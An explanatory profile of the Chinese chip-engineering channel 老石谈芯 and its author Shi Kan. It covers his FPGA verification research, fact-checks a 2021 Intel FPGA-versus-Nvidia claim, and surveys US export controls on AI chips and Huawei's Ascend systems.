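# 老石谈芯 (Lao Shi Tan Xin): a Chinese chip engineer's channel on AI chips and export controls

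## The engineer, the channel and the chips it explains

老石谈芯 (Lao Shi Tan Xin) is a Chinese-language channel about semiconductors, the chips inside phones, computers and data centres. It appears on the video sites Bilibili and YouTube, and on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app that also hosts articles. Its author, Shi Kan (石侃), is an engineer who designed chips for Intel in Britain and now does research at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The name means roughly "Old Shi talks chips". *Lao* ("old") before a surname is a friendly way to address a colleague, and 谈芯 ("to talk chips") sounds the same as 谈心 ("to have a heart-to-heart") because the characters for "chip" and "heart" are both pronounced *xīn*.

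The United States controls the export of advanced AI chips to China, and people disagree about how much AI computing China can do without them. Most people who follow this debate have never designed a chip, so they have to rely on someone who has. How far they can rely on Shi depends partly on which parts of the subject he has worked on.

### Shi Kan's career

Shi's staff biography at the Institute of Computing Technology (ICT) does not mention the channel. However, in ISCAS's *ENCORE* (2023), a notice for a talk on 17 May 2023, the Academy's Institute of Software introduced the speaker, Dr Shi Kan of ICT, as the well-known Bilibili uploader "老石谈芯", but gave no audience figures to support that description. The notice and Shi's ICT staff page list the same personal website, so they refer to the same person.

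According to his staff page at 中科院计算所 (ICT's Chinese name), he worked on his doctorate at Imperial College London from December 2011 to July 2015, then went straight to Intel's British research and development centre, where he was a senior chip design engineer until September 2021. He was also a research scientist in Intel's research arm. In December 2021 he joined ICT, which is on the US Entity List, so controlled exports to it need a licence. His rank there is 副研究员, literally "associate researcher", though ICT's English biography calls him an "associate professor".

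At Imperial he studied circuits run at clock speeds too high for all their signals to settle, which makes some answers wrong. Shi and his colleagues studied how much accuracy a designer loses for a given gain in speed, and which forms of arithmetic keep the errors small. One of them, online arithmetic, computes the leading digits of a number first, so errors from running too fast affect only the last digits. Two papers from this work won awards from HiPEAC, a European computing network.

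At Intel he worked on the company's first infrastructure processing unit (IPU), a device that takes over a data-centre server's networking and storage work so that the main processor is free for customers' programs. ICT describes him as a core member of the team that developed it and brought it to mass production. On his own *About* page, Shi describes himself more modestly as a former design engineer who contributed to the project, codenamed Big Springs Canyon.

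He also sits on a technical committee of the foundation behind RISC-V, an open instruction set (the list of basic commands that a processor understands). Anyone may build a processor around RISC-V without buying a licence. He has written a book in Chinese on FPGAs, the reconfigurable chips he has worked with throughout his career. 中科院计算所 also lists him as an executive member of the China Computer Federation's committee for popularising science.

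### CPUs, GPUs and FPGAs

A CPU (central processing unit) is the general-purpose processor in a laptop or server. It has relatively few powerful cores, each of which works through a list of instructions and can choose its next instruction based on the last result. This makes it good at varied work, such as running an operating system, but inefficient at repeating the same calculation a billion times.

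A GPU, or graphics processing unit, has thousands of small arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. Engineers developed it to colour the pixels of an image, where each pixel needs much the same calculation and can be calculated independently. Neural networks suit the same design because most of their work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and a chip can calculate each entry in the result separately. This is why companies train and run most AI models on GPUs.

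An FPGA, or field-programmable gate array, is a chip containing a grid of small logic blocks with switchable wiring between them. An engineer writes a description of a circuit, software turns the description into settings for the blocks and switches, and the chip then behaves as that circuit. Loading new settings turns it into a different circuit. An FPGA doesn't run a list of instructions unless someone builds a processor inside it. The switches take up space and slow signals down, so a chip designed for only one job will usually do that job faster and on less power. FPGAs are useful when the job keeps changing, or when too few customers want a circuit to justify making a dedicated chip.

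FPGAs can also do AI work. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #FPGA* includes an announcement from Altera, the FPGA maker that Intel owned for most of Shi's years there. The announced chip has more than 3.8 million logic elements and high-speed memory in the same package. Altera lists AI among its uses, alongside firewalls, 5G equipment and broadcasting.

### Checking a processor before anyone makes it

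Shi's recent research depends on another use of FPGAs, as stand-ins for chips that have not been made yet. A mistake in a finished chip is hard to patch, and the maker may have to produce the chip again. So designers spend much of their effort on verification, checking that a design works as intended before sending it to a factory.

The usual tool is software simulation, in which an ordinary computer calculates what every signal in the design would do, one clock tick at a time. Engineers can see everything this way, but it is very slow. For the largest chips, according to Verification Academy's *Verification Acceleration for ASIC and FPGA Designs*, the job is too big even for thousands of CPUs running for many years. Loading the design into an FPGA is much faster because the circuit then runs in hardware, but it is harder to see what is happening inside. Each probe uses up some of the FPGA's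 circuitry, and sending the readings to another computer slows everything down again.

ENCORE, which Shi and four colleagues presented in 2023, combines the speed of testing a design on an FPGA with the ability to examine faults in detail. It needs an FPGA that has ordinary processor cores built into the same chip. The design under test runs in the reconfigurable part, while the built-in cores run a software emulator, a program that imitates how a correct processor would behave. Both execute the same code, and extra circuits compare their key registers, the small stores in which a processor keeps the values it is working on. If two values differ, ENCORE pauses the run and passes a snapshot of the design's state to a software simulator, which is slow and so is used only for the moments around an error, where an engineer can examine the fault in full detail.

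The team tested ENCORE on RISC-V processor designs and benchmark programs, and ISCAS reports a speed-up of more than 44,000 times over software simulation, the slowest option. At that rate, a check that takes ENCORE one second would take a simulator over twelve hours. The figure doesn't show how much faster ENCORE is than other FPGA systems.

Later work from the same group focuses on the tests themselves. *TurboFuzz* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), with Shi as corresponding author, uses FPGAs to speed up fuzzing, in which a machine runs huge numbers of generated programs on a processor and checks for misbehaviour. *ISAAC* (2025), which describes a system in which language models help to write the tests, still repeats the old complaints that FPGA-assisted checking in general is prone to stall on long runs and offers limited visibility. Its remedy also involves snapshots.

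### AI accelerators, memory and links

An AI accelerator is any chip built or adapted to speed up AI calculations. Examples include GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips, which Huawei calls neural processing units (NPUs). Makers often advertise an accelerator's peak performance, the number of operations per second it could do if every arithmetic unit were always busy. Real tasks reach only a share of that peak, called utilisation, which can be surprisingly small.

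Huawei's latest large machine links 1,024 Ascend 950 cards into one computer, housed in a wall of black cabinets, according to 杨 (2026), who reported from the World AI Conference in July in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*. Its peak speed is one exaflop, or a billion billion operations per second, on 8-bit numbers, and double that on 4-bit numbers. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, so a peak figure means little without the bit length. The 8-bit figure works out to just under a quadrillion operations per second for each card.

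Suppose one such card runs a language model with 70 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the model), each stored in one byte. To produce the next fragment of text for a single user, the chip has to read all 70 billion bytes from memory. If the memory delivers 3.5 trillion bytes per second (a round figure for illustration), the chip can produce at most 50 fragments per second. Each parameter needs about two operations per fragment, a multiplication and an addition, so the arithmetic comes to about 7 trillion operations per second, less than one per cent of the card's peak. A chip with twice the peak and the same memory would be no faster at this task.

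Operators reduce the problem by serving many users at once, so that each memory read supports more computation. Chip companies address it with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor and linked to it by a very wide connection. AMD (2026) mentions the HBM4 generation alongside performance in its one-line pitch for the new MI400 GPUs.

The largest models do not fit on one chip, so the links between chips also become a limit. Each chip works on its share and must then exchange results with the others before any of them can continue. In his interview with 杨, Dong Longfei of Moore Threads, a Chinese GPU maker, compared 256 cards to an orchestra of 256 musicians who all play well alone but find it hard to play together. Huawei, which had large clusters to promote, made a similar case at its developer conference in Beijing in May. According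 to 张 (2026), in *鲲鹏昇腾开发者大会2026在京举办 共筑Agentic AI时代算力底座*, AI tasks differ in how much they need calculating speed, memory or links, but the links set the upper limit for a large cluster. The point is common across the industry, and SiliconANGLE, in *AI infrastructure systems redefine the AMD-Nvidia rivalry as inference reshapes the market* (2026), described AMD and Nvidia as now competing over entire racks of equipment.

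Shi may have been at the Huawei conference. traeai's *什么是 石侃*, a profile that software compiled from a single article, lists him as a guest on a roundtable there, but traeai warns that its AI-written pages can contain errors, so the listing needs checking. If it is right, viewers would want to know when he discusses Huawei's chips, although a seat on a panel is a slight connection and is not evidence of payment.

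### Design and manufacturing

Designing chips and manufacturing them are separate industries. Nvidia and AMD design their processors and pay a specialist factory, called a foundry, to make them. The foundry builds up the circuits layer by layer on discs of silicon called wafers. Other plants then cut up the wafers, test the pieces and package them. For an AI accelerator, packaging includes joining the processor to its HBM. A country can have excellent designers and still be short of chips if its foundries cannot make features small enough or if too many of the chips on each wafer are faulty.

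Few people have worked in all of these stages. Xie Zhifeng, a co-founder of the Chinese foundry SMIC, has worked in design, wafer manufacturing, packaging and testing, as 王 (2026) recounts in *独家对话中芯国际联合创始人谢志峰（下）*. Of China's memory makers, he rates Yangtze Memory (YMTC) as the best in the world at flash storage, but puts ChangXin (CXMT), which mainly makes working memory, the category that includes HBM, two generations behind the leaders.

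Shi's published work is almost entirely about chip design. His *Publications* page lists 20 selected works from 2013 to 2026. Of the twelve from his time at ICT, ten are about verification, one is about starting up cloud software faster, and one, with 37 authors, describes how a large team developed a fast RISC-V processor. The earlier eight are nearly all about arithmetic circuits. The paper closest to manufacturing, from 2013, is about testing the power switches inside chips. The list has nothing on trade law, how foundries make chips or how much AI computing power any country has. It also has nothing from 2017 to 2021, when he was working on products at Intel, so it understates his practical experience with data-centre hardware.

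Shi draws on his own work when he explains how an FPGA differs from a GPU or why a processor takes so long to check. He has no comparable record on foundry output, the wording of American export rules or China's total stock of AI chips. He may well be right about those subjects, but the reliability of his claims there depends more on his sources than on his professional background.

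## What the channel publishes, and one AI-chip comparison checked

Shi started by teaching FPGAs and gradually moved towards commentary on the chip industry. The fullest record of his output is Ecosyste.ms' copy of *awesome-fpga*, a reading list that a GitHub user compiled. It gives the dates and titles of posts on Bilibili and WeChat, but no texts, transcripts or view counts.

The copy mixes posts from several accounts, so a title listed under the channel's name may be someone else's. Some are easy to confirm as Shi's. The title of an April 2023 video refers to "my paper" on making chip verification 40,000 times faster, which must be ENCORE. A June 2021 title mentions two years spent writing a chip book with no code in it, and ICT's biography of Shi includes a book on FPGAs. A December 2022 tutorial covers designing a robotic arm, and the list also links to a robotic-arm project by a user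 named "shilicon", which is the name of Shi's personal website.

He also tended to follow a video with an article on the same subject within a few days. The list includes pairs on an FPGA learning plan (4 and 9 November 2020), the robotic arm (11 and 14 December 2022) and the closure of a chip company (22 and 23 May 2023). On this evidence, 24 videos and 17 articles are probably his. A series on deep learning and a set of beginners' exercises, such as lighting an LED, probably belong to other accounts, because the dates jump backwards where those posts begin.

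This selection shows the range:

| Date | Format | Title (translated, some shortened) |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Article | What is an FPGA engineer's core competitive strength? |
| June 2020 | Video | The unique advantages of FPGA chips in the age of AI |
| September 2020 | Video | The obvious weak spot of Chinese-made chips: FPGAs |
| November 2020 | Video | A day in the life of a chip engineer |
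| January 2021 | Video | How does this Intel AI chip outperform Nvidia by 20 times? |
| April 2021 | Video | How Microsoft became the world's biggest customer for FPGAs |
| July 2021 | Video | Inside XiangShan, an open-source RISC-V processor |
| December 2021 | Article | The next ten years are a golden decade for China's chip industry |
| May 2022 | Article | I quit, came home and gave up a million-yuan salary: am I mad? |
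| November 2022 | Video | Seeing a lithography machine for the first time |
| April 2023 | Video | ChatGPT is a huge hit, so why has Nvidia won again? |
| May 2023 | Video | OPPO's 50-billion chip dream is shattered: was Zeku a mistake? |

A lithography machine projects circuit patterns onto wafers. Zeku was the chip-design unit of the Chinese phone maker OPPO, which closed it in May 2023. The XiangShan video is an interview with Bao Yungang of ICT, which Shi joined five months later. Bao also co-authored the ENCORE paper.

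The last titles that are clearly Shi's date from May 2023. A later one that may also be Shi's celebrates Nvidia's market value passing $3 trillion. The list dates it to 6 June 2023, but Nvidia reached that value in June 2024, so the listed date is probably a year too early. The title follows Shi's videos in one copy of the list but appears among other accounts' industry news in Ecosyste.ms' second copy, so its author is uncertain. In May 2026 traeai still described Shi as a Bilibili creator, but its profile of Shi has no episodes.

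### Audience and tone

Many of the titles are for people who want to work on chips. Shi offers a learning plan, a list of what to study before applying to a leading company, and a video explaining every electronics degree and the industries each leads to. An article from February 2022 addresses how students at lower-ranked universities can get an internship at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Practising engineers are more likely than students to read a comparison of Verilog and Chisel, two languages for describing circuits. Five of the 24 videos are about work habits and daily life, including his desk and the note-taking program Notion.

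The later titles need less background, because anyone who follows business news could be curious about OPPO's failure or Nvidia's success. Shi competes for those viewers with the usual promotional language. The full title of the OPPO video advertises the most in-depth analysis on the whole internet.

His outlook on China's chip industry is mixed. In a 2020 title he called FPGAs the industry's obvious weak spot, and in another fifteen months later he announced a golden decade. The second title appeared in the month he started at ICT, when he had just committed his own career to the industry. In an April 2023 title he told chip workers that their good days were still to come (好日子在后头). Chinese speakers use that phrase both sincerely and as a sarcastic warning of trouble, and the title alone doesn't show which he meant.

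All of this evidence is limited because a title shows a subject and a tone, but not what Shi argued, which sources he cited or what qualifications he added. None of the 41 titles mentions export controls, Huawei or China's total computing power. The compiler was collecting material on FPGAs, so Shi may well have covered those subjects in posts that the list leaves out.

### Where the figure of 20 comes from

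The January 2021 video is a good one to check because its title contains a number. A week after posting it, Shi asked in an article whether the Stratix 10 NX was the "strongest" FPGA of the AI age and had surpassed the GPU. Intel had launched that chip seven months earlier as its first FPGA optimised for AI, according to AIwire's *Intel Debuts Stratix 10 NX FPGAs Targeting AI Workloads* (2020). The video is almost certainly about the same chip.

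Its probable source is *Beyond Peak Performance* (Boutros, Nurvitadhi and colleagues, 2020), a paper presented the month before, at a conference on 9–11 December 2020. The paper found that the Stratix 10 NX was on average 24 times as fast as Nvidia's T4 GPU and 12 times as fast as Nvidia's V100 GPU. Intel's estimates from the chip's launch fit the title less well. A benchmark note on Altera's documentation site puts the chip at 2.3 to 9.5 times the speed of a V100, depending on the model.

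The paper is about inference, which means running a trained model. The team tested matrix-vector multiplication, simple layered networks and three kinds of recurrent network. A recurrent network processes a sequence, such as speech or a sentence, one step at a time and carries information from each step to the next. These were reasonable choices for 2020. Boutros and colleagues cite a Google study in which layered and recurrent networks made up 90 per cent of the company's data-centre AI work in 2017.

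To run them, the team built a processor inside the FPGA, based on a Microsoft design called Brainwave. The processor keeps all of a model's parameters, or weights, in memory on the chip, next to the circuits that use them, so it never fetches them from outside. Its batch size, the number of requests it processes together, is six, split into two groups of three.

The comparison was fair to the GPUs in most respects. The team tried every combination of number format, memory mode and hardware setting and kept the best result for each task. But the GPUs were at a disadvantage because Nvidia's library for neural networks had no routines for 8-bit numbers, so they ran the networks on longer numbers while the FPGA used 8-bit ones. The T4's peak speed falls from 130 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers to 65 trillion with 16-bit ones.

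### Why the GPUs sat idle

The T4 and the Stratix 10 NX have similar theoretical peaks of 130 trillion and 143 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The gap in the results comes from how much of its peak each chip used. At a batch size of six, the T4 averaged 1.5 per cent of its peak and the V100 3 per cent.

A GPU does its AI arithmetic in tensor cores, which multiply one block of numbers by another and are efficient when both blocks are large. With only a few requests, each block of weights is multiplied by just a few columns of input, which takes very little time. The tensor cores have no direct connections to one another, so each writes its part of the answer to memory and waits for the others to finish. The GPU then has to read the combined answer back before it can start the next operation. In a recurrent network this happens at every step, because a step cannot begin until the previous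 one has ended, and some of the test sequences had 256 steps.

With more requests in each batch, the GPU does more arithmetic between waits and so wastes a smaller share of its time. Even at a batch size of 256, though, the T4 reached only 13.3 per cent of its peak and the V100 17.8 per cent.

On the FPGA, engineers can wire the output of one unit straight to the input of the next, so partial results don't have to go through memory. *Real Performance of FPGAs Tops GPUs in the Race to Accelerate AI*, Intel's own white paper on the results, by Nurvitadhi, D'Souza and Won, describes another disadvantage of the GPU. Its tensor cores need their numbers in a particular order, and rearranging them can take several trips to memory. An FPGA can rearrange them on the way to the arithmetic units.

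The FPGA's best result shows how peak and utilisation combine. Its design used 67,200 multipliers for the main calculation. Each performs two operations (a multiplication and an addition) per clock tick, and the clock ticks 300 million times a second:

67,200 × 2 × 300 million = 40.3 trillion operations per second

On the largest simple recurrent network, the design reached 80.3 per cent utilisation:

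40.3 trillion × 0.803 = 32.4 trillion operations per second

The peak in this calculation is 40.3 trillion, while Intel advertises 143 trillion for the chip. Intel's figure assumes that every tensor block (the FPGA's counterpart of a tensor core) is multiplying at 600 million clock cycles a second. The team's design ran at half that speed and used 57 per cent of the blocks for the main calculation. Measured against the advertised peak, the best utilisation is about 23 per cent, and the average falls from the paper's 37.1 per cent to about 10 per cent. This makes the FPGA look less exceptional, but it doesn't affect the 24-fold and 12-fold comparisons, which are based on measured speeds.

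### What happens with more requests

The lead depends heavily on batch size. Boutros and colleagues report these average speeds for the FPGA, relative to each GPU:

| Requests at once | Against the T4 | Against the V100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22.3 times | 9.3 times |
| 6 | 24.2 times | 11.7 times |
| 32 | about 5 times | about 2 times |
| 256 | 1.58 times | 0.7 times |

"Twenty times" is a fair rounding of the results against the T4 at three or six requests. It is too high for the V100 at any batch size in the table, and at 256 requests the V100 is faster than the FPGA. The headline comparison also uses the batch size the team designed for. At eight requests, the FPGA needs two passes of up to six requests each, which leaves four of the twelve places empty and cuts its efficiency to 67 per cent.

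Small batches matter in practice because a speech service that waited for 256 people to talk before answering any of them would keep the first caller waiting. Among networks of one recurrent type, the FPGA's slowest result was 1.1 milliseconds for a 256-step sequence, which is fast enough for a live conversation. When the team included the time needed to move data in and out, the FPGA was still 11 to 19 times as fast as the T4 on simple recurrent networks at a batch size of six. It was 15 to 25 times as fast as the V100 on short sequences, but only 5 to 6 times as fast on long ones.

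The FPGA was also 12 to 16 times as energy-efficient as the T4. Its board drew more power, 54 to 70 watts compared with 27 to 45, but did far more work.

None of this applies to training. Training usually involves large batches, and the paper has no training tests. It also has no tests of transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. The closest figure is Intel's launch estimate that its chip would run BERT, an early transformer, at only 2.3 times the speed of a V100 with one request at a time.

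Size is the other obstacle, because the largest network in the tests had only about 8.4 million weights. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier memory example is more than 8,000 times as large, and at one byte per parameter it would fill the on-chip memory of over 4,000 of these FPGAs. According to EEJournal, the Stratix 10 NX also has up to 16 gigabytes of HBM, but that is still too little for such a model. Fetching the weights from HBM would also lose the advantage of having them beside the arithmetic units.

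The GPUs were not Nvidia's newest, either. Nvidia had already announced the A100, but Boutros and colleagues couldn't get one to test, and they considered it a poor match because its manufacturing process was more advanced. A viewer who took the title to mean that Intel had overtaken Nvidia in AI chips generally would have been wrong. Whether the video itself left that impression depends on how Shi explained the test conditions.

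### Intel's interest, and Shi's

Intel made the chip, and five of the paper's eight authors worked for the Intel group responsible for it. The others were at the University of Toronto and Carnegie Mellon University. Shi was not an author, but he still worked for Intel when he posted the video, so he was promoting his employer's product against its main competitor. He was also writing his book on FPGAs, whose subtitle calls them the driving engine of the AI age, which gave him another professional reason to want FPGAs to matter in AI.

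This is a conflict of interest that viewers needed to know about, but it doesn't make the numbers wrong. The paper describes its method in detail and reports the V100's win at 256 requests, which a purely promotional document would be unlikely to include. Shi's job also put him in a good position to understand why an FPGA could beat a GPU at this task.

Intel's marketing was less careful. The white paper by Nurvitadhi and colleagues, one of whom was a product marketing manager, repeats the 24-fold and 12-fold results in its conclusion without the batch size. Its summary table covers only batches of three and six. The paper also recommends the chip for real-time video analysis, although the underlying study had left image-processing networks for future work. In April 2021 Intel wrote on its FPGA blog that FPGAs could outperform GPUs for some AI tasks. Shi's title has no equivalent of the important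 qualifier "some".

### FPGAs in AI by 2026

EEJournal argued in 2020 that Intel wanted to stop Nvidia's advance into data centres, and that the difficulty of programming FPGAs was an obstacle. Boutros and colleagues tried to address this by letting developers write ordinary software for the processor inside the FPGA. *Beyond the GPU* (2025) still describes FPGA programming as slow and laborious, while GPU developers have mature tools such as Nvidia's CUDA.

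FPGAs are still used in AI, though mostly not for the largest models. *Architectural Design and Performance Analysis of FPGA based AI Accelerators* (2026), a review, recommends them for devices outside data centres that need to respond quickly on low power, and for trying out new accelerator designs. For large data centres, it favours chips built only for neural networks, which are faster and more efficient but can't be reconfigured after manufacture.

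The FPGA's advantage on small, urgent jobs has held up in newer tests. *Accelerated Digital Twin Learning for Edge AI* (2025) compares FPGAs with GPUs at learning digital twins, computer models that track a real system such as a patient's body. On one task, the FPGA did 8.8 times as much work per watt as the GPU and needed less than 1/28 of the external memory. The study distinguishes this kind of work from cloud AI, where GPUs perform best because they do far more calculation on each piece of data they fetch. Altera still lists the Stratix 10 NX for AI tasks that need quick responses, with the same advertised peak of 143 trillion operations per second.

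## Export controls and China's compute capacity: what the channel can be checked against

No transcript or article found so far shows Shi discussing American chip rules, Nvidia's models for China, Huawei's Ascend chips or the supply of Chinese GPUs, so there is no basis for judging his accuracy on these subjects. Viewers who hear him discuss them can still check much of what he says, because the American rules contain exact thresholds and several groups have estimated how many AI chips China makes and owns.

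The date of an episode matters because the export rules keep changing. Ecosyste.ms lists Shi's video about ChatGPT and Nvidia's success under 9 April 2023. At that point Nvidia could legally sell its A800 chip to China, but a video saying so would have been out of date by November.

### How the A800 stayed legal for a year

The US Commerce Department introduced its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip scored at least 4,800 on what the rules now call total processing performance and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Total processing performance is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers.

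Nvidia's A100 can do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100's link ran at 600 gigabytes per second, so the chip reached both limits. Nvidia cut the link to 400 gigabytes per second for the A800, Ni Hao reported in the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, in November 2022. The Chinese law firm Han Kun Law Offices (2024) notes that Nvidia did not change the computing speed, so the A800 still scored 4,992. The H800 was a similar adaptation of the newer H100.

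The A800 was as fast as an A100 on a model that fitted on one card, but slower when hundreds of cards had to keep exchanging results, as they do in training a large model.

The A100's score is easy to get wrong. *HuaWei Ascend 910B*, a Chinese web page comparing the two companies' chips, lists 624 trillion next to the 312, as if it belonged to a different version of the card. The 624 is the speed with sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Using it gives a score of 9,984, double the correct one. The A100's ordinary 8-bit speed is also 624 trillion, but multiplying that by 8 gives the correct score of 4,992.

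In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link test. According to Han Kun Law Offices, it used performance density instead, a chip's score divided by its area. This prevents a company from getting round the limit by selling several small, fast chips in place of a big one. Tom's Hardware reported in *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* that the change ended sales of both chips. The government also blacklisted two Chinese GPU designers, Biren and Moore Threads, which put their access to advanced foundries at risk. An account of the 2023 rules that covers only Nvidia's sales therefore omits part of their effect on Chinese supply.

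### The H20 and the controls on memory

Nvidia's next model for China, the H20, does 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 2,368. That is less than half the A100's score and just under the 2,400 at which a second tier of controls would have applied to it. But Nvidia gave it 96 gigabytes of fast memory and a link of 900 gigabytes per second, a speed that was possible because the export rules no longer tested link speed.

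The H20 is better than its score suggests because of its memory. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model answering one user, an A100 reads about 2 trillion bytes per second, so it can produce at most 29 fragments of text per second. The H20 reads about 4 trillion and can produce at most 57. It is roughly twice as fast at this task, even though it can do less than half as much arithmetic per second. The A100 is stronger for training, where arithmetic matters more. A commentator would therefore have been wrong to call the H20 useless, given its speed at answering users, or as good as the banned chips, given its weakness at training.

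On 2 December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, Washington restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) itself, which Chinese and American AI chips both need. Welch and Schneider (2024), in *Biden’s Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*, suggested that Chinese stockpiling might already have made the new rules partly obsolete. Soochow Securities (2025), a Chinese broker, dates the ban to January 2025 instead, a discrepancy that can be checked against the published rule.

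Restrictions on selling the H20 in China changed repeatedly in 2025. In April the US government placed the chip under export controls, using a limit that Soochow Securities says covers memory and link bandwidth combined. In July the Trump administration decided to let sales resume, which upset some of Washington's national security experts, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). In September, Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025) reported that Chinese regulators had barred the country's biggest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, including the RTX Pro 6000D, a newer model built to comply with American rules. Nvidia had already stopped expecting Chinese orders for the H20, as Bishop noted in *Nvidia and China; EU and rare earth magnets* (2025).

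### The H200

The H200 is much more powerful. Its 16-bit speed of about 989 trillion operations per second gives it a score of roughly 15,800, more than three times the 2022 threshold. President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers and would pay 25 per cent of the revenue to the US government. The Commerce Department formally approved the sales on 13 January 2026.

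*施加种种限制,暴露“防华”心态 ,美有条件“放行”H200芯片* (Li and Li, 2026) describes strict conditions on the sale of H200 chips to China. An outside laboratory must test the chips before they go to China. Chinese customers may receive no more than half the number that American customers buy, and Nvidia must show that there are enough in the United States. The buyers must prove that they have adequate security and may not use the chips for military purposes. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, thought the cap might be hard to enforce.

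The US had given permission, but the next day DW's *消息人士：中国海关不允许英伟达H200芯片入境* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese customs was refusing to let the H200 in. A claim that China "can buy" the H200 is true only if both governments allow the sale. The American terms are nearly eleven months old, so a claim about what Nvidia may sell in December 2026 needs checking against the current regulation.

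China's refusals have led to an argument about how good its own chips are. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race*, a letter in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter from September 2025, took the ban on Nvidia purchases as a signal that China had progressed enough to stop depending on American designs. The ban could also have another motive. The telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang told Global Times that Chinese companies would struggle to find room to develop if Nvidia and other foreign firms dominated the market for long. A government that agreed with him might block imports before its own chips were as good as foreign ones, to guarantee customers for them.

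Bishop's account, which draws on the Financial Times, fits either explanation. Regulators had asked Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu to report how their chips compared with Nvidia's China models. Nvidia had weakened those models to satisfy American rules, so they are much easier to match than the chips it sells elsewhere.

### Comparing single chips

Specifications are the easiest evidence to find and are useful for comparing chips, but a commentator who picks only some of them can give a false impression. In September 2025 Chinese state television showed a table of Chinese and Nvidia chips. EEFocus' *国产 AI 芯片 “破局”,央视曝光平头哥、华为追平英伟达,全球算力格局重塑* (2025) said in its headline that Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and Huawei had caught up with Nvidia.

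T-Head's chip compared well. It had 96 gigabytes of memory, the same as the H20, and its link ran at 700 gigabytes per second, between the A800's 400 and the H20's 900. But the comparison does not support the headline's claim about Huawei. EEFocus rates Huawei's Ascend 910B as relatively weak on all three features it discusses (the amount of memory, the type of memory and the link), and it does not discuss calculating speed.

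Simple arithmetic exposes other errors. *HuaWei Ascend 910B* lists the A100 at 4.7 trillion operations per second per watt. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second, so it would draw about 66 watts, but it actually draws 300 to 400. The page's figure for the Huawei chip is just as implausible, because it implies 1,820 trillion operations per second at the stated 350 watts, more than twice the speed of the later and larger Ascend 910C.

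CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that real hardware improvement accounted for only 75 per cent of the theoretical maximum increase between Huawei's original Ascend 910 of 2019 and its 910B of 2022. Huawei had also reduced the number of active cores. CSET thinks this was probably because SMIC, the Chinese foundry, was producing too many faulty chips or had too little capacity. Even so, Huawei had designed a faster chip that a factory in China could make, and a commentator who dismissed the 910B altogether would miss this.

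The 910C combines two 910Bs in one package. DW's *川普禁NVIDIA晶片出口中國 「副作用」讓華為受惠？* cited sources in April 2025 who said it wasn't a technical breakthrough but could rival the H100. Its peak 16-bit speed is about 780 trillion operations per second, 79 per cent of the H100's 989 trillion. "Rival" is generous but not absurd as a description of peak speed, though real speed differs from peak speed.

Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT shows why the bit length matters. Lockwood, who keeps detailed notes on AI hardware, lists its top version at 1,034 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, the 950DT performs 547 trillion, 30 per cent less than the 910C. Comparing its 8-bit figure with the 910C's 16-bit figure would make it look a third faster instead. Its advantages are efficient use of shorter numbers and memory that delivers 4 trillion bytes per second.

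### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs into one system, according to XPU.pub's *Huawei’s Ascend 910C and 384-NPU CloudMatrix Fill China’s AI Void*. It is usually compared with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 GPUs. The chip-research firm SemiAnalysis compared the two in April 2025. A petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second, here on 16-bit numbers.

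| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 |
| Peak speed | about 300 petaflops | about 180 petaflops |
| Peak speed per chip | 0.78 petaflops | 2.5 petaflops |
| High-bandwidth memory | 49 terabytes | 14 terabytes |
| Power | 559 kilowatts | 145 kilowatts |

Huawei's system has 1.7 times the peak performance of Nvidia's, but it uses more than five times as many chips, each less than a third as fast as Nvidia's. It also needs about 2.3 times as much power for each operation.

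There is still a good case for the approach. Customers care about the whole machine, and CloudMatrix can hold a much larger model in memory than Nvidia's system can. It can also read that memory about twice as fast, which helps when a model is generating text. China has been adding electricity supply quickly, so its companies may be able to accept higher power use. A machine like this also depends on its network, and Huawei has long experience building telecoms networks.

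The approach is less convincing as an answer to a shortage of chips. It uses more processors per unit of performance and over three times as much HBM as the Nvidia system, and the United States restricted HBM in December 2024. A bigger machine also has more links and parts that can fail.

Huawei plans much larger systems. Lockwood describes the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, scheduled for the last quarter of 2026, with up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips in 160 cabinets. Huawei also proposes to join 64 SuperPoDs into a cluster of over 520,000 chips. A video about such a cluster would need to make clear whether Huawei had announced it, delivered it or connected it to power.

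### How many chips Huawei can make

System figures do not show how many systems Huawei can build. According to XPU.pub, the Wall Street Journal estimated that Huawei would ship 800,000 AI chips in 2025. The proposed cluster would use about two-thirds of that number.

A count of chips is ambiguous unless it specifies the model, because one 910C contains two 910Bs. The combined peak would be about 624,000 petaflops if all 800,000 chips were 910Cs, and about half that if all were 910Bs.

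Lockwood attributes the 910C's processors to SMIC. But the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that TSMC in Taiwan had made more than two million Ascend processors that reached Huawei through other companies. Huawei could use that stock in chips it sold later, so its 2025 shipments are weak evidence of what Chinese factories can produce on their own.

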